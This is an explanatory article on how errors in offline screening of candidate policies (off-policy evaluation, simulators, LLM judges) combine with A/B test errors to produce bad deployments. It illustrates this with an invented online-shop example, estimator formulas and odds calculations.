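# Offline screening followed by an online A/B test: how screening errors lead to bad deployments

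## What is a two-stage selection pipeline, and what can go wrong in it?

A two-stage selection pipeline is a way for an organisation to choose which version of an automated system to deploy. In the first stage, it scores many candidate versions on data it already holds, without showing any of them to users. In the second, it gives the few best-scoring candidates to randomly chosen users and compares the results with those of the version now in use. In *Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms*, Gruson, Chandar and colleagues (2019) gave rough figures for the music service Spotify, where about 200 ideas a week could go through offline tests and about 5 through online tests. At those rates, about 195 of every 200 ideas would be dropped before any listener had reacted to them.

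The number of users is the tightest limit on how many candidates can be tested online. An online test has to separate a candidate's effect from the normal variation in people's behaviour, and in a mature product the effects are tiny. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when AI agents at Google changed the training method of a YouTube video ranker, the main site-wide metric rose by 0.06% (95% confidence interval 0.03% to 0.09%). Detecting a change that small takes a huge number of users. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025 (*Mark Zuckerberg*) that the company's advertising team already had more good ideas than it had computing power or groups of people to test them on. Each test needs hundreds of thousands or millions of people, and Meta was short of them even with three and a half billion users.

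An online test can also take up to several weeks, according to Gruson and colleagues, especially where behaviour follows a weekly or seasonal rhythm. It needs more engineering too. Trying an idea offline may only require changing a setting, while an online test requires a version reliable enough to serve real traffic, and building one for every idea would be far too expensive. Finally, many ideas are bad, and the users who get them suffer for it, even if the harm is only that they lose interest and leave.

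Spotify has since greatly expanded its testing, but still describes testing all its ideas as a constant struggle. It counted more than 250 experiments a year on its mobile home screen in 2023, and Spotify's *Beyond Winning* (2025) reports 520 in a year from 58 teams, or about ten new ones a week.

The supply of ideas has also grown, because AI agents now write and screen candidates by themselves. In *MLE Agents*, Li, Liang and Raj (2026) ran 1,097 candidate changes to a Meta search ranker through offline evaluation in 31 days, kept 325, and sent one consolidated model to an online test of about a week. The 325 were mostly steps in building a single model, not rivals for one slot, so the ratio is not directly comparable with Spotify's 200 to 5. Wang and colleagues report that agents at YouTube run around a hundred experiments a week, up from between one and ten under human engineers.

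### The terms

A *policy* is a rule that decides what a system does in each situation, such as which playlist to show, what price to quote or how a chatbot replies. The *current policy* is the one now in use. Each time a policy acts, the organisation can record the situation, the action and the *reward*, a number it has chosen to measure good outcomes such as clicks or sales. These records are the *logged data*. The policy that produced them is the *behaviour policy*, which is often the current policy.

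The *policy value*, written J, is the average reward a policy would earn if the organisation deployed it. For a system that acts once per visit, J is an average over visits. For a system that takes a series of actions, Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, define it as

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where π is the policy, r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number no greater than 1 that can give later rewards less weight, and E is the average over everything that might happen under π. Nobody observes J directly. Both stages of the pipeline only estimate it.

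An *offline screen* is any evaluation without live users that ranks the candidates and decides which go online. The *shortlist*, or top-k, is the k candidates with the best offline scores. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, separate offline from online evaluation by timing. Online feedback comes from users after they receive the recommendations, while offline feedback is older than the recommendations, which no user ever receives. An offline score is therefore a guess about how users would have reacted, and it can be badly wrong.

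An *A/B test* randomly assigns users to the current policy or to a candidate and compares the results. Each policy in the comparison is an *arm*, and the current policy's arm is the *control*. A test can have more than two arms, and Castells and Jannach note that companies commonly compare several policies at once. Users do not know which arm they are in. In the playlist tests that Gruson and colleagues ran in summer 2018, each arm received about 1% of users.

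The *online test budget* can mean either the number of policies in an A/B test or the number of users exposed to them. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, define it as the number of policies that go online. They mention that one could instead count trajectories (complete runs of interaction) or single time steps, but they count policies so that each researcher can decide how much data a reliable estimate needs. Kiyohara and colleagues use the same definition and call the number k. Zuckerberg's complaint is about the number of users exposed. An organisation can change either number while holding the other fixed. For example, testing five candidates with 20,000 users each exposes 100,000 people, as does testing ten candidates with 10,000 each, but the second test includes twice as many policies and provides less data on each.

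Real pipelines often have more than two steps. *PEAR* (2026), a framework from an e-commerce search team, has four: a replay of old data, an evaluation on shadow traffic, a quick online test and a longer online test on which the team bases its decision. These steps still fall into two stages, because a model estimates how good a candidate's rankings are in the first two steps, and real users' responses count only in the last two. *SAGE* (2026) describes a simpler pipeline for job search, in which candidates that pass an offline selection go to an A/B test that determines the winning variant.

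### One shop, 200 ranking rules

In this invented example, an online shop has two million visitors a month and wants a better policy, or rule, for ordering the products on its search page. The reward is a purchase that the customer keeps rather than returns, and a policy's value is the number of kept purchases per 100 visitors. The current policy has a true value of 4.00.

The shop starts with logs of which products each visitor saw, in what order, and what the visitor bought and kept. Its engineers then write 200 candidate ranking rules, most of which differ only slightly in how much weight they give to price, popularity, reviews and delivery time.

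Next, in the offline screen, the shop uses the logs to compute a score for each of the 200 rules as an estimate of the rule's value. This takes a night of computing, and no visitor sees anything new. The shop then selects the five rules with the highest scores, so k = 5.

Engineers now prepare those five rules to run on the live site. For a month, the shop assigns 1% of its visitors, or 20,000 people, to each rule and another 20,000 to the control group. The remaining visitors see the current policy and are not part of the comparison. The test budget is five policies, or 100,000 users if we count the people exposed to them.

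At the end of the month, the shop counts kept purchases in each arm. It decided beforehand to deploy the candidate with the highest result, as long as that candidate beats the control by more than chance would usually produce. The table compares what the shop sees with the true values, which it cannot see.

| Policy | True value | Offline score | Offline rank | A/B result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy (control) | 4.00 | – | – | 3.85 |
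| Rule 88 | 3.00 | 4.90 | 1 | 3.05 |
| Rule 120 | 3.95 | 4.70 | 2 | 4.25 |
| Rule 41 | 4.20 | 4.60 | 3 | 4.10 |
| Rule 9 | 4.00 | 4.55 | 4 | 3.90 |
| Rule 163 | 4.00 | 4.50 | 5 | 4.05 |
| Rule 17 | 4.40 | 3.80 | 112 | not tested |

Rule 120 has the most kept purchases, 850 against the control's 770, so the shop deploys it to everyone. But its true value is slightly lower than that of the policy it replaces.

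Most companies use a stricter decision rule than this shop's. Spotify ships a change only if at least one metric it hoped to improve has clearly risen and no other metric has clearly worsened. The second condition covers *guardrail metrics*, such as crash rates, which a team isn't trying to improve but won't allow to get worse. Other organisations accept some harm in exchange for a gain. Meta launched the model that Li and colleagues tested, which raised search volume by 0.23% (±0.15%) but made the page slower to appear. Li and colleagues point out that an agent working only on ranking quality would not have revealed that trade-off by itself.

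### Three losses

The shop has lost something in three different ways.

Rule 17 is a *missed winner*, a good candidate that the screen removes before it can reach the online test. It was the best of the 200 candidates, and deploying it to all two million visitors would have brought 8,000 more kept purchases a month than the current policy. Perhaps it favours products that the current policy seldom showed, so the logs contain little evidence of how well they sell. The screen alone caused this loss, because it removed rule 17 before the A/B test began. A longer shortlist would have made up for a smaller ranking error, but the screen put rule 17 in 112th place. If the screen had ranked the rules correctly, even a shortlist of one would have included rule 17.

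*Test-time harm* is the loss suffered by users who are given a bad candidate during the A/B test. Rule 88 caused this kind of harm. It led to one fewer kept purchase per 100 visitors than the current policy would have, so about 200 of its 20,000 visitors left without something they would otherwise have bought and been happy with. Rule 41 produced about 40 extra purchases over the same month, but these were made by different visitors. The screen contributed to the harm by putting rule 88 on the shortlist, and the budget determined how many visitors received it. With 40,000 visitors per arm, the loss would have been 400 purchases. The number of policies tested also matters, because each additional place on the shortlist could go to another bad rule.

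Rule 120 is a *false winner*, a candidate that the organisation deploys after the A/B test even though it is no better than the current policy, or is harmful. Its shortfall is only 0.05 kept purchases per 100 visitors, but across the whole site that adds up to about 1,000 a month until somebody notices. In one month, rule 120 does five times as much harm to the shop's customers as rule 88 did in the test.

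Every stage had a hand in this last loss. The screen overrated rule 120 and let it in, and it also shut out rule 17, which would probably have beaten it. The user budget left each arm small enough for luck to lift a mediocre rule and depress the control, while the policy budget gave luck five chances to do so. The shop's decision rule then accepted the result at face value. A fault in the test itself can do the same damage, which is why Spotify treats an experiment as invalid if, for instance, the arms did not receive the intended shares of users. (The size of the budget does not move the three losses in the same direction, so a shop cannot simply spend its way out of all of them.)

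These losses begin when the screen scores a good policy too low or a poor policy too high. Kiyohara and colleagues stress the distinction because the usual measures of an estimator's accuracy can be the same for both errors. The low score for rule 17 made the shop miss a large improvement but put no visitors at risk. The high score for rule 88 didn't directly make the shop miss an improvement, but it used up one of five places and put 20,000 visitors at risk.

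### What the A/B test can repair

The A/B test corrected the screen's mistake about rule 88. The screen had ranked the rule first of 200, but in a month of real use it scored 3.05, far below the control's 3.85. If the shop had trusted its offline scores and deployed the top rule directly, all two million monthly visitors would have had the worst policy in the table. The test still exposed the mistake only by serving some visitors badly.

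In practice, online tests catch many bad changes that passed an earlier review. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, reports that Spotify withdraws 42% of the changes it tests after guardrail metrics show a regression, although all of them had passed an internal review. Rydberg is somewhat inconsistent about what the figure covers, and at one point includes changes that only failed to improve their target. The 42% is also not an error rate for offline screens, because an internal review relies on people's judgement rather than an offline estimate from logs. It does show how often a careful organisation gives users a change that it then has to withdraw. In the two parts of Spotify that run about 80% of its experiments, only about 12% of experiments end in a win.

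Rule 41 was better than the current policy and reached the test, but another rule scored higher there by luck. The shop could reasonably test Rule 41 again, because the rule's result over 20,000 visitors was above the control's.

The shop has no A/B result for rule 17, because an A/B test compares only the policies it includes. Adding users or analyzing the data more carefully would not produce one. The shop would also have no reason to suspect a problem, since its records show that it caught a harmful rule in time and deployed an apparent improvement. Some systems do reconsider rejected candidates. Every day, YouTube's online agent ranks all its past candidates again, using live experiment results as well as offline scores, and chooses which ones should get traffic. But a candidate that has never been online still has no live result of its own to offset a poor offline score.

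## Why do offline estimates err, and in which direction?

A log holds users' responses only to the old policy's choices, so screening a candidate policy means inferring how users would have responded to its choices. Estimating a new policy's value from such a log is called *off-policy evaluation* (OPE). One basic method is to give extra weight to the occasions when the old policy did what the new one would have done. The other is to fit a model to the log and use it to predict the missing responses.

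An *estimator* is a formula that estimates a policy's value from logged data. Its *bias* is the average error it would make across many logs collected in the same way, and its *variance* measures how much its estimates would vary between those logs. Most attempts to reduce one increase the other.

### Reweighting the log

Importance sampling, also called inverse propensity scoring, gives each logged reward a weight. For a log of n requests,

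J_IS = (1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ, with wᵢ = π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ|xᵢ).

Here xᵢ is the situation, aᵢ the logged action and rᵢ the reward. The behaviour policy took that action with probability μ(aᵢ|xᵢ), and the candidate would take it with probability π(aᵢ|xᵢ). An action the candidate would choose twice as often therefore counts double. The estimate is unbiased if the behaviour policy had some chance of taking every action the candidate might take. Its weakness is variance, which grows as the two policies differ more.

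Gruson and colleagues illustrate this with a playlist that the old policy shows with probability 0.001 and the new one with probability 0.5, which gives a weight of 500. Suppose the log holds 1,000 requests and the reward is 1 if the listener streams the playlist. Each recorded stream then adds 500/1,000 = 0.5 to the new policy's estimated stream rate. The playlist should appear only about once in the log, and there is about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that it never appears and adds nothing to the estimate.

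Suppose that listeners stream this rare playlist 30% of the time when they see it, and any other playlist 20% of the time. The new policy is then worth 0.25 streams per request and the old one 0.20, a large improvement. In about 74% of possible logs, nobody streams the rare playlist, and importance sampling puts the new policy at about 0.10, half the value of the old one. In about 22%, there is one stream of the rare playlist and the estimate is 0.60. In the rest, there are two or more, and the estimate exceeds one stream per request, which is impossible for the true value. The estimates average 0.25 over all possible logs, as expected in theory, but no single log gives an estimate close to that.

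The usual remedy is *capped importance sampling*, which replaces each weight wᵢ with min(wᵢ, c), where c is the largest weight allowed. With a cap of 10, one stream of the rare playlist adds 0.01 to the estimate instead of 0.5. The estimate then varies little from log to log, but it stays near 0.10, so the cap reduces variance but adds bias.

*Normalised importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

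J_NIS = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

This estimate can never exceed the largest reward in the log. If the rare playlist is missing, the remaining weights add up to about 500 instead of 1,000, so dividing by their sum doubles the estimate to 0.20. This amounts to assuming that the missing playlist would have done as well as the others. Analysts can also cap the weights before normalising them. The table compares the four versions for three possible logs when the true value is 0.25.

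| Rare playlist in the log | Chance | Importance sampling | Capped at 10 | Normalised | Capped and normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never appears | 37% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Appears once, no stream | 26% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Appears once, streamed | 11% | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

(In the remaining 26% of logs the playlist appears at least twice.)

Real weights can be far larger than 500 in a product recommender, where an action is a whole ranked list and there are about nine billion ways to choose and order 5 products out of 100. In *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) looked for a workable cap on a real A/B test at the advertising company Criteo, where the differences of interest are around 1%. They needed a cap below 100 to keep the variance low enough, but one above 10²³ to guarantee a small enough bias.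 They also point out that capping causes little bias only if the new policy does badly on the actions it favours more than the old one does, which is an odd assumption for a policy designed to be an improvement.

### Predicting the missing rewards

The *direct method* avoids weights. Analysts fit a model q(x, a) that predicts the reward of action a in situation x, and then average its predictions over the actions the candidate would take:

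J_DM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) q(xᵢ, a).

The variance is usually low, because no single request can dominate the sum. The bias comes from the model, which learned mostly from actions the old policy chose often, while the candidate may choose others. For the rare playlist, a model with no examples might predict the 20% average, or 30% because the playlist resembles some popular ones. Either prediction rests on the model's assumptions, because the log has no evidence about that playlist. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in a simulated advertising system with up to six candidates. A standard direct method picked the best candidate 96% of the time when the candidates' choices overlapped heavily with the log, and 67% when they overlapped little.

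*Doubly robust* estimation starts from the direct method and uses importance weights to correct the model's observed mistakes:

J_DR = J_DM + (1/n) Σ wᵢ(rᵢ − q(xᵢ, aᵢ)).

The estimate is unbiased if either the weights or the model is correct. A good model also lowers the variance, because it leaves only small residuals for the large weights to multiply. This helps less when rewards are rare and noisy. Gilotte and colleagues give the example of display advertising, where about one ad in a thousand gets a click. Even a perfect model predicts something like 0.001 while the actual reward is 0 or 1, so the residual is almost as noisy as the reward and the estimator behaves much like plain importance sampling.

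An estimator can predict values accurately and still rank candidates poorly. Malmir and colleagues also tried the estimators on five candidate ad rankers at Meta whose real click rates were known from an A/B test. Importance sampling with estimated weights was off by 4% on average, compared with 14% for the standard direct method. Yet importance sampling picked the best of the five in only 24% of trials, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing, while the direct method picked it in 36%. This is probably because much of the direct method's error was common to all five candidates and so cancelled out when they were compared. The candidates were also nearly tied, so even a small error could reorder them.

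### Errors that compound over a sequence

A chatbot or a tutoring program acts many times in one visit, and each action affects what happens next. *Per-decision importance sampling* weights the reward at step t by the product of the ratios for all the actions so far, w₀ × w₁ × … × wₜ. Suppose the old policy chose between actions A and B at random with equal probability, and a candidate chooses A 99% of the time. After ten steps, a logged visit in which the old policy chose A every time has a weight of about 926, and only one visit in 1,024 has that sequence of actions.

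In *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) consider a 50-step task that gives a reward only if the same particular action is taken at every step. The log would need more than 10¹⁴ visits before importance sampling ranked the policy that always takes this action above a policy that chooses actions by coin toss even half the time.

*Marginal importance sampling* replaces the long product with a single ratio for each state and action:

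J_MIS = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ ρ(sₜ, aₜ) rₜ, with ρ(s, a) = d_π(s, a) / d_μ(s, a).

Here d_π(s, a) is how often the candidate would be in state s and take action a, and d_μ(s, a) is the same for the behaviour policy. As Kiyohara and colleagues explain, these weights do not depend on the length of the sequence, which reduces the variance. But nobody knows how often an untried policy would reach each state, so analysts have to estimate the ratio from the log, and errors in that ratio bias the offline estimate.

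The direct method also has a version for sequences, *fitted Q-evaluation*. It learns a function Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the candidate afterwards. The fitting procedure repeatedly adjusts Q until

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γQ(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state in the log and a′ is the action the candidate would take there. The model is therefore learning partly from its own predictions, and an error about late states can spread back to early ones. (Doubly robust estimation extends to sequences too. Thomas and Brunskill, in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, developed an early version whose errors were often orders of magnitude smaller than those of existing methods.)

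Fitted Q-evaluation also needs a log that contains the states the candidate policy would reach, and randomising individual actions may not produce them. A customer who has received small random discounts for a month is not in the same state as one who has received large discounts every day. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports an experiment in which the correlation between estimated and true values was −0.04, useless for ranking, when the log came from one randomised policy that took each action some of the time. The correlation was −0.33 with a log from the policy in regular use, and 0.70 with a log that mixed several past policies.

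Recent results on simulated robots are also discouraging. Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning*, trained 16 candidate policies on each of 16 datasets and ranked them with fitted Q-evaluation. On a scale where 0% is a random policy and 100% is the best result that further training could have reached, the top-ranked candidate averaged 31%, while the truly best candidate averaged 79%. The estimates often correlated with the true values, so they contained some information, but picking the top-ranked candidate used it poorly.

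### What the log leaves out

If the old policy never took an action, the log has no *support* for it. Importance sampling sums over logged actions, so the missing action adds nothing to the estimate, however good it is. The direct method has to extrapolate and can err in either direction. This problem is common because many production systems deterministically show the item with the highest score. For such systems, *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports severe bias in existing methods that rely on randomness in the logged choices.

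A longer log from the same policy does not fix missing support. Malmir and colleagues derive an upper limit on the direct method's error that has three parts: the model's error where the log has good coverage, the error from a finite sample, and the share of the candidate's choices with little or no coverage, multiplied by the largest possible reward. More data can shrink the first two parts but not the third. If 15% of a candidate's choices have no coverage and rewards lie between 0 and 1, missing coverage alone could put the estimate off by as much as 0.15, however many requests the organisation logs.

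Analysts often look for trouble with the *effective sample size*, (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ², which is small when a few requests carry most of the weight. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) supports its use for ranking, in advance, how risky different estimates are. The playlist example shows how it can mislead. If the rare playlist appears once in the 1,000 requests, the effective sample size is about 4, which is a fair warning. If it never appears, all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is a perfect 1,000, although the log contains nothing about half of what the new policy would do. (The average weight, which should be close to 1, is then only 0.5, so a careful analyst could still notice.)

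A similar problem arises with chatbots, because the action is a whole response and two different chatbots rarely write the same one. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared five chatbot policies on 4,961 prompts, using a stronger model's ratings as the truth. Stabilising the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the log to over 80%, but importance sampling still put only 47% of pairs of policies in the right order, slightly worse than chance. The old chatbot had produced too few responses of the kind the new ones would typically give, and this coverage falls exponentially with the length of the response.

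The log can also be *confounded*, meaning that something it does not record influenced both the old policy's choice and the reward. For example, the staff of an online shop might move garden furniture to the top of the search page on days when they also email customers a discount code. If the log records the position but not the code, furniture will appear to sell well because it is at the top, and any candidate that puts it there will be credited with sales the discount caused. More data would reduce the estimate's variance but not this bias. Malmir and colleagues note that in advertising systems, auctions, audience targeting and business rules change the ranker's output after it has made its choice, and the log does not show how. The probabilities that importance sampling needs are then unavailable.

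Finally, offline estimates can err because users change. All these estimators rely on people responding to an action as they did when the log was made, and a log from December may not predict their behavior in January. The available actions can change too. Gruson and colleagues treated the set of playlists as fixed, while acknowledging that playlists are added and removed. Some changes don't harm a screen. If every candidate would perform 10% worse in January, all the estimates are too high but the ranking is still right. A change that affects some candidates more than others, such as a sudden loss of interest in Christmas music, can reorder them.

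### Screens that measure a stand-in

Many organisations screen candidates without using logs. They may run a benchmark, ask a learned model to rate the output, or let simulated users try the product. None of these measures the policy value J. Each measures a stand-in for it, and the score has three parts:

score = J + (stand-in − J) + noise.

The middle term has the same role as bias in OPE. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) points out that a learned simulator that underestimates every policy by the same amount still ranks them perfectly. The gap matters for a shortlist only if it differs between candidates.

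Landesberg and Narayan describe how language models that act as judges tend to reward long, elaborate answers whatever their quality, which inflates a wordy chatbot's score more than a concise one's. They corrected a judge's scores using a small set of trusted ratings for one chatbot. The correction also worked for three other versions, but it overrated a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31, so a screen of this kind would have made its largest error on the worst candidate.

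Simulated users introduce a different error by being too easy to deal with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks, all served by the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models gave the agent a higher success rate than people did. These models volunteered all the relevant details at the start and stayed polite when the agent made mistakes. This behavior would probably help a candidate that is bad at asking questions more than one that is good at it, so the inflation is unlikely to cancel out when candidates are ranked.

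The benchmark's definition of success was also a stand-in, because it checks whether the database ends up in the expected state. People judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations the benchmark counted as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those it counted as successes.

Offline estimates can be too low as well as too high. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) sorted shopping tasks by how often an agent completed them with simulated users. On tasks it never completed in simulation, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks it completed 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Part of the first gap is expected because the sorting used only five runs per task, and an agent can fail all five by chance. The results also depended on the simulator.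 On the full set of retail tasks, changing the language model that simulated the customer raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

Such faults can be hard to notice. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a test in which simulated users gave more favourable feedback to one selected agent. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of four suites of checks for simulator quality detected it. A simulator may also be a poor predictor of real performance. *AnyRank* (2026) reports that, for robots told to put a carrot in a bowl, the correlation between policies' performance in a learned simulator and in reality was only 0.18.

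### Which way the error points

In a two-stage pipeline, the direction of an error matters as much as its size. In the shop example, screening missed rule 17, a winner, because of an underestimate, and visitors saw rule 88 because of an overestimate. Kiyohara and colleagues show that accuracy measures can fail to capture this difference. They construct two estimators that have the same mean squared error (11.3) and the same rank correlation with the truth (0.413), and both rank the best policy first. One underrates some good policies and the other overrates some poor ones, so only the second includes poor policies in the top three it sends to the A/B test.

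Some offline estimates err in a predictable direction. When rewards cannot be negative, capping importance weights leads to underestimates on average, because it reduces the weight on rewards from actions that the new policy chooses much more often than the old one. Screening therefore tends to reject some policies that would have won the A/B test. Evaluating a policy on the same data used to build it tends to produce overestimates, because the policy is partly fitted to noise in that data.

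Capping and normalising together can produce both errors. If listeners stream the rare playlist only 5% of the time, the new policy is worth 0.125, much less than the old policy's 0.20. The capped and normalised estimate is still about 0.20, as it was when the playlist was a hit, so a large improvement and a serious mistake both look no different from the old policy.

Plain importance sampling would score this bad policy at about 0.10 in 95% of logs and at 0.60 or more in the rest. If a shop had 100 candidates that each favoured a different unpopular item, about five would get these inflated scores and make the shortlist.

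Doroudi and colleagues show that an unbiased estimator can favour the worse of two policies. They call a selection method *fair* if it picks the better policy at least as often as the worse one, and importance sampling can be unfair. In one of their examples, an agent moves along a chain of ten positions. Going left earns 1 point and sends it back to the start. Going right earns nothing until it reaches the far end, where each further step right earns 10. Over 200 steps, a policy that nearly always goes right earns more than eight times as much as one that nearly always goes left. The log comes from an agent that chose at random, so both policies are equally far from the one that produced the data. With 1,000 logged runs, importance sampling still gave the policy that goes left a higher estimate about 60% of the time, and the normalised version did so about 95% of the time. An agent choosing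 at random rarely reaches the far end and stays there, so most logs contain little of the reward that the better policy would earn.

Doroudi and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees fairness. For two policies whose largest possible weights are W₁ and W₂ and whose largest possible rewards are R₁ and R₂, it is enough that

W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ ≤ |J₁ − J₂| √(2n / ln 2).

Comparing the original playlist policy with the current one under this condition would take about 35 million logged requests, although in this simple case 10,000 would already be enough for importance sampling to favour the better policy. The paper acknowledges that its guarantee is too cautious for much practical use.

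Another of their examples is closer to what a chatbot or a learning app might face. Half of all visits last 2 steps and half last 80. One policy does well in the short visits and the other in the long ones, so their true values are about 1.4 and 39.6 respectively. Importance sampling typically estimated them at 0.98 and 0.01. The long visits had almost no influence on the estimates, because multiplying 80 ratios together nearly always gives a weight close to zero. In this example the policies do not affect how long a visit lasts, but in a real product they often do. The same distortion can then favour a bad policy because it makes people give up early.

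## How does a screening error become a bad deployment?

A candidate that the screen overrates does lasting damage only if it also passes the A/B test. How often that happens depends on the accuracy of both stages and on the initial mix of good and bad candidates. A candidate is *good* if its true value is higher than the current policy's, and *bad* otherwise.

### The odds chain

Suppose the two stages make their errors independently, so that a bad candidate which has slipped through the screen is no more likely than any other bad candidate to slip through the test. (This fails when both stages miss the same harm.) Bayes' rule then gives the odds that a deployed policy is good:

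odds = (G / B) × (s_G / s_B) × (t_G / t_B)

Here G and B are the numbers of good and bad candidates, s_G and s_B are the shares of each that pass the screen, and t_G and t_B are the shares that pass the A/B test.

Suppose 20 of 200 candidates are good and 180 are bad. A screen that passes 70% of the good candidates and 10% of the bad ones sends 14 good and 18 bad candidates to the A/B test. If the test passes 80% of those good candidates and 2.5% of those bad ones, an average of 11.2 good and 0.45 bad candidates are deployed. That is a ratio of about 25 to 1, so about 4% of deployments are bad.

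| | Good | Bad | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 20 | 180 | 90% |
| On the shortlist | 14 | 18 | 56% |
| Deployed | 11.2 | 0.45 | 4% |
| Deployed if every candidate went to the test | 16 | 4.5 | 22% |
| Deployed if the screen picked 32 at random | 2.6 | 0.7 | 22% |

The table assumes that the organisation deploys everything that passes, as companies do when they accumulate many small improvements. More than half of the shortlist is bad even though the screen is fairly accurate, because bad candidates initially outnumber good ones by nine to one. The A/B test multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by 32, compared with 7 for the screen, but without the screen 22% of deployments would be bad. A random screen gives the same 22%, because it leaves the odds at 1 to 9, and it also discards most of the good candidates.

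A screen can be worse than choosing candidates to test at random. If it passed 5% of the good candidates and 10% of the bad ones, about 36% of deployments would be bad.

The screen in the example also removes six good candidates, about five of which would have passed the A/B test. But it reduces the number of tests the organisation runs from 200 to 32, and the number of bad candidates shown to users from 180 to 18.

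The 2.5% applies only to candidates exactly equal to the control. Teams usually call a difference significant if identical policies would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, and half of those chance differences favour the candidate. A candidate that is truly worse passes less often. How much less depends on how far it falls short relative to the *standard error*, the typical size of the chance error in the measured difference, which shrinks as traffic grows. A candidate one standard error worse than the control passes about 0.15% of the time, and one 2.8 standard errors worse passes about once in a million tests. If many of the 180 bad candidates are clearly worse than the current policy, the example therefore overstates the number of false winners, and most of those that pass are useless rather than harmful. Both conclusions assume that the test measures what matters to users.

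The 80% pass rate also applies only to a true gain of 2.8 standard errors. A candidate with half that gain passes 29% of the time.

### How often tested ideas succeed

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, applied the same rule to success rates that large companies or their staff had published. They use the term *false positive risk* for the probability that a significant win has no real effect behind it:

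risk = 0.025π / (0.025π + power × (1 − π))

where π is the share of tested ideas with no real effect, and *power* is the probability that the test detects a real one.

| Source | Success rate | Risk at 80% power | Risk at 50% power | Risk at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 6% | 9% | 20% |
| Bing | 15% | 15% | 22% | 41% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22% | 31% | 53% |
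| Airbnb Search | 8% | 26% | 37% | 59% |

Kohavi and colleagues warn that the companies may have counted successes in different ways and that nobody knows the true success rates. The success rate is the share of ideas that really are improvements, which differs from the win rate, the share of tests that end in a win. In a note on the paper, Kohavi calculates the share of ideas that are not improvements as π = (power − win rate) / (power − false positive rate). Spotify reports a 12% win rate for its busiest teams. With 80% power and a 2.5% false positive rate, π is about 88%, and about 18% of wins would be false. These figures are rough because Spotify also requires that no other metric gets worse, and many of its tests check maintenance work that nobody expected to improve anything.

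These rates describe ideas that somebody had already chosen to build and test, so they already include the effect of any review or offline screen. Multiplying by the screen's ratio again would count that effect twice. A company whose tested ideas succeed 10% of the time should expect about 22% of its wins to be false even after screening. If its screen were as good as the one in the example, only about one in 64 of the company's original ideas would have been good. In the example, 44% of the shortlist is good, which is higher than any rate in the table, so 4% bad deployments is an optimistic figure for a mature product.

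Direct evidence points to a similar share of false wins. In *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, Berman and Van den Bulte (2022) analysed 4,964 effects from 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform. About 70% of the true effects were zero. Null effects made up 18% to 25% of results significant at the 5% level, and 28% to 37% of those significant at the 10% level. The 5% result matches the 22% above partly by luck, because their count includes significant losses as well as wins and their share of null effects is lower than 90%. They advise expecting one in five significant interventions to be ineffective once deployed.

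AI coding tools affect the first ratio in the chain because they let a team produce many more candidates. Rydberg imagines a team that goes from shipping 10 features a quarter to 40 while half of its features still make the product worse, so the number of harmful features rises from 5 to 20. Likewise, in the odds chain, more candidates of the same quality increase the number of bad deployments proportionally but don't change their share of all deployments. But the extra candidates may well be weaker if the team used to build its best ideas first. If only five of 200 extra candidates were good, the share of bad deployments would rise from about 4% to 6%, and their expected number would double.

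### When candidates are more or less good

Sorting candidates into good and bad hides how good or bad they are. In a simple continuous model, the true value and the offline score each have a bell-shaped distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlation between them is r. The current policy has a true value of 0, so half of the candidates are better than it.

A candidate with offline score s then has an expected true value of r × s. Its actual value varies around that with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). The top 5% of candidates have a mean score of 2.06, so the mean true value of the shortlist is 2.06r. The probability that a candidate with score s is worse than the current policy is

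Φ(−rs / √(1 − r²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Correlation r | Mean true value of the top 5% | Chance that a candidate scoring 2 is worse than the current policy | Same chance if only 10% of candidates beat the current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 26% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 12% | 63% |
| 0.8 | 1.65 | 0.4% | 30% |

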